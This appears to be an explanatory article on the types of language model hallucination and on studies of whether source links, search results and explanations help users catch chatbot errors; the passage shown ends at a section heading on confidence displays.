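# Types of language model hallucination and the interface features that help users detect them

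## What kinds of error are called hallucination, and what must a user compare to find each?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes text by repeating that prediction. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to reply to a user's typed request, known as a prompt.

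Hallucination is the usual name for replies that sound plausible but are false, unsupported, contrary to the request or inconsistent with themselves. An invented court case is a hallucination. Many researchers also count a summary that misreports its source, an answer to a question that the user wanted translated, or a calculation that goes wrong halfway. To find each kind of error, a reader must compare the reply with something different. Chat assistants offer different aids for this, such as links to sources, extracts from documents, restatements of the request and displays of the model's reasoning.

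Many assistants also look things up before they reply, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, divides RAG into three parts: the query, which the user types; the context, which consists of pieces of documents that a search engine returns as relevant; and the response, which the model should base on that context. The search may cover the web or a company's own files. Retrieval supplies information that the model's training lacked, but Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that even with perfect retrieval, a model may misinterpret what it receives or fail to resolve a conflict between two passages.

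### Why a wrong answer looks like a right one

Users can't tell the true parts of a reply from the false ones by the wording, because the model produces both by the same process of prediction. Training may make this worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares models to students facing hard exam questions. It argues that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, so a model optimised for high scores will guess in the same confident tone it uses for everything else.

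Readers are bad at spotting hallucinations unaided. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over three rounds recognised errors less often as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Expertise helps only partly. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined model answers to questions about scholarly articles. Some answers cited page 13 of a ten-page article, or Table 19 of an article with four tables. The experts rarely caught invented citation details, and one did so only by chance, after seeing a mistake in their own name. Once they had a written inventory of errors to look for, five of them found such details.

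### Four comparisons

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) provides a frequently cited classification. It divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the output disagrees with the real world, and failures of faithfulness, where the output disagrees with the user's input or with itself. Both categories have subtypes, and the examples of each subtype show what a user would have to do to notice it.

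Factual errors are either contradictions or fabrications. A contradiction gets a checkable fact wrong. For example, a model asked about Thomas Edison's main contributions replies that he developed the first practical telephone and invented the light bulb. Alexander Graham Bell developed the telephone, so the reply names the wrong person. Edison improved earlier designs of the light bulb, so the reply misstates his relation to it. A fabrication has no basis in fact. Asked about the environmental impact of building the Eiffel Tower, a model replies that the work drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction, an animal that never existed. The model also claims that the tower started the global green architecture movement, which Huang and colleagues class as an overclaim, a fabrication by exaggeration.

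To find a factual error, the user must compare the answer with an outside source or with something they already know. The two forms of factual error differ in how hard they are to check. An encyclopedia article on the telephone quickly shows whether Bell invented it. There is no article on the Parisian tiger, so the user has to decide how long to search before concluding from the lack of evidence that the claim is false.

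An instruction error is a departure from what the user asked for. For example, a user asks the model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, so fact-checking won't reveal the error. To find it, the user must compare the reply with the request. Huang and colleagues limit the category to unintended departures from harmless instructions and exclude deviations that serve safety guidelines.

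In a context error, the model misreports or adds to a text that the user or a retrieval system supplied. For example, a passage places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. To find the error, the user must compare the summary with the passage.

A logical error lies inside the answer. The model solves 2x + 3 = 11 step by step. It subtracts 3 from both sides and correctly gets 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and announces x = 3. The user can catch this with no outside material, by checking whether each line follows from the one before. (The survey's running text gives the faulty result as x = 4, which happens to be the right answer; the version in its table is the one that makes the point.)

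Each comparison suggests a feature that would put the needed material in front of the user.

| Type of error | What the user compares the answer with | Candidate feature |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The world, through an outside source | Source link: a link or citation attached to a claim |
| Instruction error | The request and its constraints | Request display: the task as the system understood it |
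| Context error | The supplied or retrieved text | Passage display: the text from which a claim is said to come |
| Logical error | The other parts of the same answer | Reasoning trace: the steps the model writes before or with its answer |

The right-hand column is a hypothesis. It assumes that users will look at the right material when it is in view, that they will notice the mismatch, and that the feature will not make the answer more persuasive. Any of these assumptions may be wrong, and only experiments with users can test them. Two other features do not fit the table because they give the user nothing to compare. A confidence indicator shows the model's confidence as a number, colour or phrase, and an error flag marks a part of the answer that a separate automatic checker found suspicious. At best, these features show the user where to start checking.

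A user may need to make several comparisons, in order, to check a single answer. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), an analysis of students' accounts of such errors, notes that before checking facts, students must establish whether the system understood the task, reached the right information and gave a complete reply. The students mostly reported invented citations and facts. The study attributes this to detection bias, since students can easily look up whether a reference exists, and does not treat it as a measure of which errors are most common.

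### Rival classifications

The four-way scheme is one of several, and the others suit people doing different work. The oldest still in wide use comes from research on systems with a single task, such as summarising or translating a given text. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor refute it. In their summarisation example, the source states that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has begun clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, that claim is an extrinsic hallucination, because the source mentions such trials but not China.

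Ji and colleagues note that the material added in an extrinsic hallucination may be correct and even useful background, though most researchers treat it with caution because it cannot be verified against the source. A reader checking a summary can confirm a contradiction by finding the sentence in the source that refutes it, but must go through the whole source to be certain that a statement was added. The scheme is of little use when the user supplies no text, and Brunello adds that it leaves out instruction-following, which has become central to how people use these models.

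*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for developers, keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines the second. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and it separates hallucination from factuality. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris Games, to name the most recent Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo 2021. The answer is wrong, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. If a model describes the collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, that is a hallucination. The distinction helps developers because the two errors have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when uncertain will invent less, but it needs something like retrieval to bring it up to date. Users cannot inspect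 the training data, so the outdated answer and the invented one look alike to them, and both require a check against an outside source.

Finer schemes exist for building automatic detectors. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) expands the classification of Huang and colleagues to eleven types. Two concern instructions: the model performs the wrong kind of task, or performs the right one but breaks a requirement such as length or format. Three concern the supplied text, which the output may contradict, embellish or leave incomplete. Two are internal to the output: contradictions or flawed reasoning, and repetitive or disjointed text. The remaining four are factual: a single wrong fact, a mistake in connecting several facts, an invented entity, and an invented claim about a real entity.

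The added detail is most useful for context errors. Xu and colleagues give the example of correcting the spelling in a sentence about a dog that barked loudly at its foe. One faulty output adds a squirrel on a nearby branch, and another shortens the sentence to "The dog barked loudly." Every remaining word in the shortened version is correct, so a user can find the omission only by starting from the source and checking what is missing from the output. A feature that shows the passage behind each claim doesn't reveal the omission, because the output contains no claim about the missing content.

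The eleven types can be hard to tell apart. Xu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, insert one error of a chosen type into each correct answer, under rules that kept the rest of the answer free of other faults. Two annotators checked the resulting test items against the definitions, and about 66 percent passed; the team edited or discarded the others. Even on this test set of single errors, the trained detector confused contradictions of the input with contradictions inside the output. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real answers often contain several overlapping errors.

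In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident wrong answers. They count hedged replies, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe", separately as expressed uncertainty because these warn the reader that they may be wrong. To classify a confident error, they ask the model the same question with different wording, instructions or settings for how it samples words, without adding hints. If any variant produces the correct answer, the model had access to the knowledge but failed to apply it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two" although they know the ark was Noah's. If every variant produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. If no variant produces the correct answer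 but at least one produces an admission of doubt, the case counts as expressed uncertainty. About ten paraphrases gave stable labels. A confabulation would be reclassified as a semantic illusion if someone later found a wording that produced the correct answer, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

The division predicts what can correct an error. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small open models, using factual questions with no documents attached. With the seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates, an average of 29.5 percent of detected semantic illusions were corrected, compared with 3.9 percent of detected confabulations. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" cut confabulations from 36 to 4 percent of wrong answers and raised expressed uncertainty from 2 to 32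 percent, while semantic illusions stayed at a little over 60 percent.

This helps a developer choose between better prompting and better retrieval. It is less useful to a user, because it covers only factual errors and the test requires the correct answer, which the user does not know. A user who asks again in different words may get a conflicting answer, which is a reason to look further. But a confabulation can also come back unchanged, and the user may then mistake the repetition for confirmation.

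*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists more categories, including errors about time, nonsensical replies and ethical violations such as defamation. Several of these overlap with other categories. For example, a defamatory falsehood is a factual error classified by its harm, and a user would still check it against an outside source. Cossio takes the overlap among published schemes as a sign that the field has not agreed on its terms.

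### Overlaps, and a dispute over the word

Each of the four types is defined by what an answer is compared with, so one claim can be an error of several types. In Brunello's example, a model receives a passage stating that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres (1,083 feet) tall and replies that it is 1,083 metres tall. The reply is a context error because it contradicts the passage, and a factual error because the tower is not that tall. A user could catch the mistake by checking the reply against the passage or any encyclopedia.

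A feature designed for one comparison can lend support to an answer that fails another. In another of the Olympic examples in *HalluLens*, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. A source link would confirm that answer, but comparing it with the document would reveal a context error. Similarly, when the model answered the translation request with "Paris", an accurate link to a page about France would only have reassured a user whose request had failed.

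Definitions inside a prompt make these categories even harder to separate. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) examines cases where a prompt gives a term a special meaning for the problem and the model reasons coherently with a different one. Such an answer breaks an instruction and contradicts the supplied text, but its steps may still follow from one another, so a user who checks the reasoning only for consistency may find nothing wrong.

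Researchers disagree about whether all of these errors should be called hallucinations. Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues include instruction and logical errors. Liu and colleagues would reserve the term for output that implies a false picture of the world, and they ask anyone who uses it to specify the reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model could see, and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output can then be judged true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. To show why these details are needed, they describe a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the supplied passage,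 but correct if it is the real world.

Under this definition, ignoring the goal is an instruction-following error and choosing a bad course of action is a planning error, and neither is a hallucination if the model has the facts right. Liu and colleagues also exclude errors of incentive, in which training has pushed a model to sound confident despite its uncertainty, although Kalai and colleagues consider that same pressure a main reason why hallucinations persist. Presumably only some logical errors would count as hallucinations. "8 divided by 2 is 3" would count because it is false in any world that includes arithmetic, but an argument whose sentences are all true and whose conclusion does not follow would not, because it contains no false claim.

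Researchers have good reason to use the narrow definition, because a drop in "the hallucination rate" means little unless everyone counts the same errors. Kim and colleagues examined papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. The broad use is more convenient for someone reading an answer, because the failed translation is as much of a problem for that person as a false date would be, and looks just as finished. Brunello observes that checking whether a model followed its instructions is a different task from checking whether the content is correct, and a reply may need both.

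### How to measure whether people catch errors

To test whether a feature helps, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept or reject. The two most informative measures are overreliance, the share of wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance, the share of right answers that they reject. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as less studied and potentially just as harmful. Researchers need both rates because a feature can lower overreliance merely by making people suspicious of every answer, which raises underreliance. To test the pairings in the table, they also need to know the type of each wrong answer and report overreliance separately for each type.

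Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that a person judges correctly, mixes the two. If p is the share of answers that are right, O the rate of overreliance and U the rate of underreliance, then

accuracy = p(1 − U) + (1 − p)(1 − O).

If 90 of 100 answers are right, a reader who accepts all of them scores 90 percent without catching any errors. A reader who catches all ten errors but wrongly rejects ten good answers gets the same score. The better the model, the less the score depends on whether readers check its answers. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, most of them with lay participants. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance.

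The two rates don't show whether a person accepted a correct answer after examining it or because it matched what they already thought. To tell these apart, 20 of the 22 experiments had some version in which participants decided for themselves before seeing the AI's advice. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the cases where the person and the system disagree. One is how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and the other is how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. This method suits diagnosis or classification, but it fits less well when someone asks a chat assistant a question because they have no answer of their own.

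The other quantity to record is the time users spend on each answer. A feature that halves overreliance but triples that time may be worth having when someone is checking a drug dose, but not when they want a restaurant recommendation. Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing the effort of thinking against its likely benefit, so people will probably skip a check at home if it takes too long in an experiment. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also recommends tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources. Someone who relies heavily on a system and seldom verifies anything may be overrelying even when the usual scores look fine because the answers in that session happened to be right.

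Trust is a weaker substitute, though researchers often ask about it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which consists of actions that others can observe. The two do not always match. Raees and Papangelis note that people can place great trust in a system that agrees with them without assessing its advice, and can depend on a system they do not much trust because they have no alternative. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured trust in wrong answers separately from how helpful people found each kind of explanation.

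Users' preferences are no more reliable. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked participants to choose the more trustworthy of two responses from a RAG system. Many chose the objectively worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Some who felt confident about the topic dismissed or overlooked the accompanying explanations.

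## Do source links help users catch factual errors?

Most widely used chatbots now put links beside their claims. These links help people catch some factual errors, but the gain is modest. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding links to a chatbot's answers reduced the share of wrong answers people accepted from about 80 to 73 percent. Those links led to real and mostly accurate pages, but in ordinary use, many links do not support the claim beside them, and most people do not open them.

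### How a link comes to stand beside a claim

An assistant can attach a link in three ways. The finished link looks the same each time, but it can mislead the reader differently.

Most RAG systems search first, and the model then adds links as it writes from the pages it receives. These links normally lead to real pages, although a page may have gone offline since the search engine last visited it. The main weakness is that the page may not support the claim it is cited for. The model may misread the page, merge facts from two pages, or put the link after a sentence that the page does not cover. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, suspect that such mismatches become more common when a model has to combine many passages.

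Other systems write the answer first and look for links afterwards. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built an experimental chatbot that worked this way. They cut ChatGPT's answer to three sentences, searched Google for the text and attached either the top result or the top five. The pages exist and usually concern the right topic, but the model didn't use them to write the answer, so they don't show where its claims came from. Readers can still use them to check the answer. If it is wrong, the search may return a page that corrects it or one that repeats the mistake, because search engines favour pages that resemble the query.

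A model can also write a reference from memory, without searching. It predicts the title or web address piece by piece, like any other text, so the reference can look right even when the source doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

Models with a search tool may still invent links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Four OpenAI search models produced a total of roughly 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. This suggests that the models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results, though only OpenAI could confirm it. The archive did have copies of 65 percent of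 the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, so those were real pages that had since disappeared.

A reader cannot tell from the link which method produced it. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) also warns against treating the links as a record of the search, because the pages a system visits are not the same as the pages it cites. If the system visited a page that contradicted its answer and did not cite it, the reader won't know.

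### Does the page exist, is it reliable, and does it support the claim?

To use a link as evidence, a reader has to answer all three questions.

Checking whether a link opens the cited source takes one click. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's test of eight AI search tools. The testers took excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose only excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools generally gave a wrong or speculative answer when they should have declined. Some links were fabricated, and others led to copied or syndicated versions of the article. The paid tools gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones.

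The test measured whether a tool could identify a known article, so its results do not translate directly into a rate of bad links in everyday answers. Rao and colleagues come closer to measuring that rate. They examined links that ten models and agents had produced for 100 research questions. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 percent of the links did not open, and 3 to 13 percent led to an address with no archived copy, which the team counted as invented. Of the links from the two deep research agents, 10.7 percent were invented, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight simpler search models. Google's agent accounts for most of that gap, with 13.3 percent invented, compared with 3.5 percent for OpenAI's. Failure rates also varied by subject. On a second set of questions, written by experts in 32 fields, 4 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics failed to open, compared with 17 percent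 in healthcare.

Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links conservative, but the estimates could be too high. The archive is incomplete, so a real page it never captured would count as invented.

Dead links are also the easiest fault to repair automatically. The same team gave three models a tool that tests each link and let them revise their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, largely because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, but most of those worked in a real browser. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. A possible drawback of repair is that readers lose the warning a dead link gives them that something is wrong,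 even if the claims are no better supported.

Deciding whether a cited page is reliable takes more judgement. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Answers with in-text citations had nine on average. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), an automatic detector classed about 16 percent of the distinct sources as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated page may be accurate. But such a page is a poor check on another model's claim, because both may contain the same error.

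A working link can also lead shoppers to a risky site, such as a shop impersonating a real retailer. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests by the company Podqi with questions about roughly 151 brands. Perplexity showed working links to risky sites in 15 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 percent and Gemini in 4 percent. Only 9 percent of the answers that showed such a site included a warning about it.

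The third question, whether the page supports the claim, is where links fail most often. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write research reports in response to 130 queries and then fetched the pages that the reports cited. For each pairing of claim and link, they recorded whether the page opened, whether it was on the same topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. These are four of the models:

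| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks, sees a live page on the right subject and stops there has made the two checks that nearly every link passes. To find the faults, they would have to read the page for the particular number, date or name. (An interface can shorten that work by showing the supporting passage itself.)

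When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the linked sources fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 92 percent of links still opened and led to relevant pages. A long report with many working links may therefore need more checking than a short answer with two.

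The support figures may be somewhat low. When a link stood at the end of a passage, the team applied it to all the preceding sentences without their own link, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. A language model also made the judgements, after the team calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand. Still, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in which human reviewers found sourcing problems in 31 percent of assistants' news answers.

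### Contradictions and fabrications

Links are more useful for catching contradictions than for catching fabrications. In the Edison example, any accurate article on the telephone would name Bell as the inventor, even if the link was poorly matched to the claim.

A link beside the claim about the Parisian tiger might lead to a real history of the Eiffel Tower. If the page does not mention a tiger, the reader learns only that this page does not support the claim. Similarly, Onweller and colleagues scored a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain, so their audit does not show how many of the unsupported claims were false.

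A search that finds nothing is more informative when a complete list exists. A journal's contents pages should list every article it has published, and a court's records every case it has decided, so a missing entry is strong evidence that the model made the reference up. No complete list exists of the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower, so failing to find a claimed effect is weaker evidence that the model invented it.

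If a link is dead, the reader can look it up in the Wayback Machine. An archived copy proves that the page existed and may show what it contained. The lack of a copy is a reason to suspect that the page never existed, but doesn't prove it.

The experiments on links and search results have mostly used errors that a good source could refute. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions with known answers. In the other large experiment, *Catch Me if You Search*, about nine in ten searches turned up a correct answer. Neither team reported results for fabrications separately, so it remains unclear how often people look for something fabricated, find nothing, and correctly conclude that it doesn't exist.

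### What happens when people have sources to check

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 US adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot got right. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each participant saw some answers with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three clickable links, some with both and some with neither.

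Each question had only two possible answers, so the rates of agreement give overreliance and underreliance directly:

| What Theta provided | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| Answer and links | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links without an explanation reduced both overreliance (agreeing with wrong answers) and underreliance (rejecting correct ones). But chatbots normally explain their answers, so it is more realistic to compare an explanation alone with an explanation plus links. In that comparison, links reduced overreliance by about six points, to roughly the level of an answer with neither. The drop was ten points when there was no explanation, but the difference may be chance,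 since the effect of links did not depend significantly on whether there was an explanation.

The better version depends on how often the assistant is right. Under the accuracy formula from the previous section, where p is the share of right answers, users' accuracy is 0.734p + 0.318(1 − p) with links alone and 0.799p + 0.231(1 − p) with links and an explanation. The two are equal when p is about 0.57. Above that, people get more questions right overall with the explanation, even though they accept more of the wrong answers. Most chatbots are presumably well above that point on everyday questions, so a company that measured only overall accuracy would keep the explanation and might never notice that users were missing more of the assistant's errors. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate assistant, which nobody tested here.

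The benefit was greater among people who used the links. When Theta was wrong, participants accepted 63.0 percent of answers after opening at least one link and 75.8 percent after opening none. When Theta was right, they rejected 18.3 percent of answers after opening a link and 25.2 percent otherwise. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may reflect who clicked and on which questions. They spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.08 minutes when they did not.

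People who opened a link still accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. The linked pages were relevant but did not always state the answer directly. For the Brazil question, the links led to population statistics, so a reader had to find two figures and compare them.

Contradictions within an explanation helped users catch wrong answers about as much as opening a source link did. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, about Brazil, Theta answered yes but then put the country's population at 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation and 83.3 percent of those with a consistent one. Because only three explanations were inconsistent, the particular questions may partly explain the difference. Still, the result fits the idea that people notice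 a contradiction more easily when they can see both conflicting statements.

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how Google results affect people's judgments of whether chatbot answers are accurate. They asked 560 US adults to rate nine answers each, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were true, three contained minor errors and three contained major ones. The control group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had typed in.

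| Group | True answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results displayed | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

People became more sceptical of wrong answers, but not of true ones, whether they searched for themselves or were shown search results. Only those who searched for themselves became more confident that true answers were true. Nahar and colleagues ruled out the quality of the results as an explanation, because the displayed results were as relevant and correct as the ones participants found. They suspect that people discount supporting evidence when it comes from the system that wrote the answer.

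Minor errors remained hard to catch. Even with search results, participants rated answers containing them above the midpoint of the scale. Participants rated answers rather than accepting or rejecting them, so their ratings can't be used to calculate overreliance rates for comparison with those of Kim, Vaughan and colleagues.

The set-up was also more favourable than an ordinary source link. The searches were based on the question alone, so the results could contradict the model's answer. Links chosen to support the model's own claim lack that independence. Users who doubt an important answer may therefore test it better by searching for the question themselves than by following the links provided.

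Participants rated the model lower when they saw search results, even though the results helped them catch errors. They gave it 3.55 out of 5 without search results, and 3.34 and 3.33 in the two search groups. A developer who went by these ratings would have removed the search results. Seeing the errors presumably lowered participants' opinion of the model, and the extra reading may have too.

### How often people open links

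People rarely open the sources cited in AI-generated summaries when they search the web. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent for pages without one.

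These data are observational, so they do not prove that the summaries caused people to click less, although the differences remained after the team accounted for query type and individual habits. The team also collected the search pages in April, after the searches took place, and recorded at most three sources per summary. A low click rate is worrying only where a wrong answer would matter, and the browsing data do not separate those searches from the many that are too trivial to be worth checking.

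People check sources more often in studies, where somebody has asked them to judge answers. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports the highest rates for ChatGPT, whose users moved the mouse over a reference about 22 percent of the time and clicked about 12 percent of the time. Users were still satisfied, mostly rating the systems above 4 points. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over a link for 9.8 percent of the answers that had one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues recorded clicks for 25.8 percent of answers with links, but 189 of their 308 participants never clicked, while 45 clicked every time. The rate was 63.8 percent in a smaller study by the same team, in which people thought aloud as they worked through questions with ChatGPT. Having to explain themselves to a researcher seems to make people check sources far more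 often than they would at home.

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). This is compatible with the lower measured rates, since someone who clicks only occasionally can truthfully say they click through.

The number of links can discourage people from checking any of them. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found a median of 6 citations per answer for ChatGPT, 12 for Google's AI Overviews and 17 for Perplexity. In the audit by Rao and colleagues, Google's deep research agent averaged 113 per question. Users are unlikely to check that many, since people who clicked links in the Theta experiment spent an extra minute on a yes-or-no question with just three.

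A rough calculation shows how much depends on opening. If c is the share of wrong answers for which people open a link, then

overreliance = c × (rate when opened) + (1 − c) × (rate when unopened).

In the Theta experiment, the rate of opening links, c, was 0.25, so overreliance was 0.25 × 63.0 + 0.75 × 75.8, or about 73 percent. If people opened links as rarely as they do in AI Overviews, overreliance would be about 76 percent. If they always opened them, it would be 63 percent, but this optimistically assumes that reluctant readers would get as much from the pages as willing ones.

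### Do unopened links mislead?

The main objection to source links is that they make an answer look researched, so people who don't open them might be worse off than if there were no links.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed real AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. It made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. Links had a larger effect on people with less education.

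Ding and colleagues found similar results with 303 people who asked their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants trusted answers with links more than answers without, and one link raised trust as much as five. Even random links, taken from other participants' questions, raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. This increase disappeared among answers whose random links participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, which is not significantly different from the 7.73 average for answers with no links. However, participants checked only 193 answers in total, and a check meant hovering over the link to see its address.

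The two experiments had different results on whether users trust bad links less than good ones, possibly because they used different kinds of bad link. Users can often tell from the address that a page is about a different question, whereas an invented address can look plausible.

Neither experiment measured how many errors people caught, but the Theta experiment did. Participants accepted 80.5 percent of wrong answers that came without links and 75.8 percent of those that came with links they did not open. Unopened links therefore did not appear to make people accept more errors, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues offer the comparison only for reference, without a statistical test, so it does not establish that the links helped. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, participants' confidence in their final answers was higher with links (5.43 out of 7) than without (4.92). Some participants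 treated missing links as a warning, and 29 wrote that they had gone against Theta for that reason.

All the links in that experiment were genuine. The balance could be different with poor links, but the evidence on this is thin. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot with only six people, Sohn, Hong and Park paired answers with either a supporting page or an unrelated one. Participants who opened the source accepted 58 percent of the answers with a supporting page and 16 percent of those with an unrelated page. Half of the answers were correct, so the unrelated pages may have led participants to reject some correct answers.

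The case for links therefore depends on getting people to open them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State study that compared several ways of prompting users to check what an assistant tells them. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Its style was more conversational for some participants than for others, and participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

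In one experiment, one group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two other groups had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the answer. Pressing it was optional for one group and compulsory for the other. A fourth group had neither feature. The icon alone did not lower trust, but people who pressed the button trusted the answer less and were less likely to accept the false claims as accurate. Nearly half of the participants who had the choice pressed it, a much higher share than click on links in most studies. These rates are hard to compare, because each person saw a single answer about health and the button was probably hard to overlook.

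Every answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so any increase in suspicion looked like an improvement. The experiment cannot show whether the button would also make people doubt correct medical information, or whether they would still press it after asking many questions in a day.

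## Do displays of the model's confidence help when there is no source to check?

A source link is useful only if a relevant page exists and someone reads it. A confidence indicator takes less effort to use, but it can only show people which answers to check, and it gives no warning when the model is confident but wrong. In the most favourable experiment, confidence marks roughly doubled the share of people who avoided the model's mistake. Other experiments found no gain in accuracy, or signs that people also rejected correct answers more often.

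### Where the value comes from

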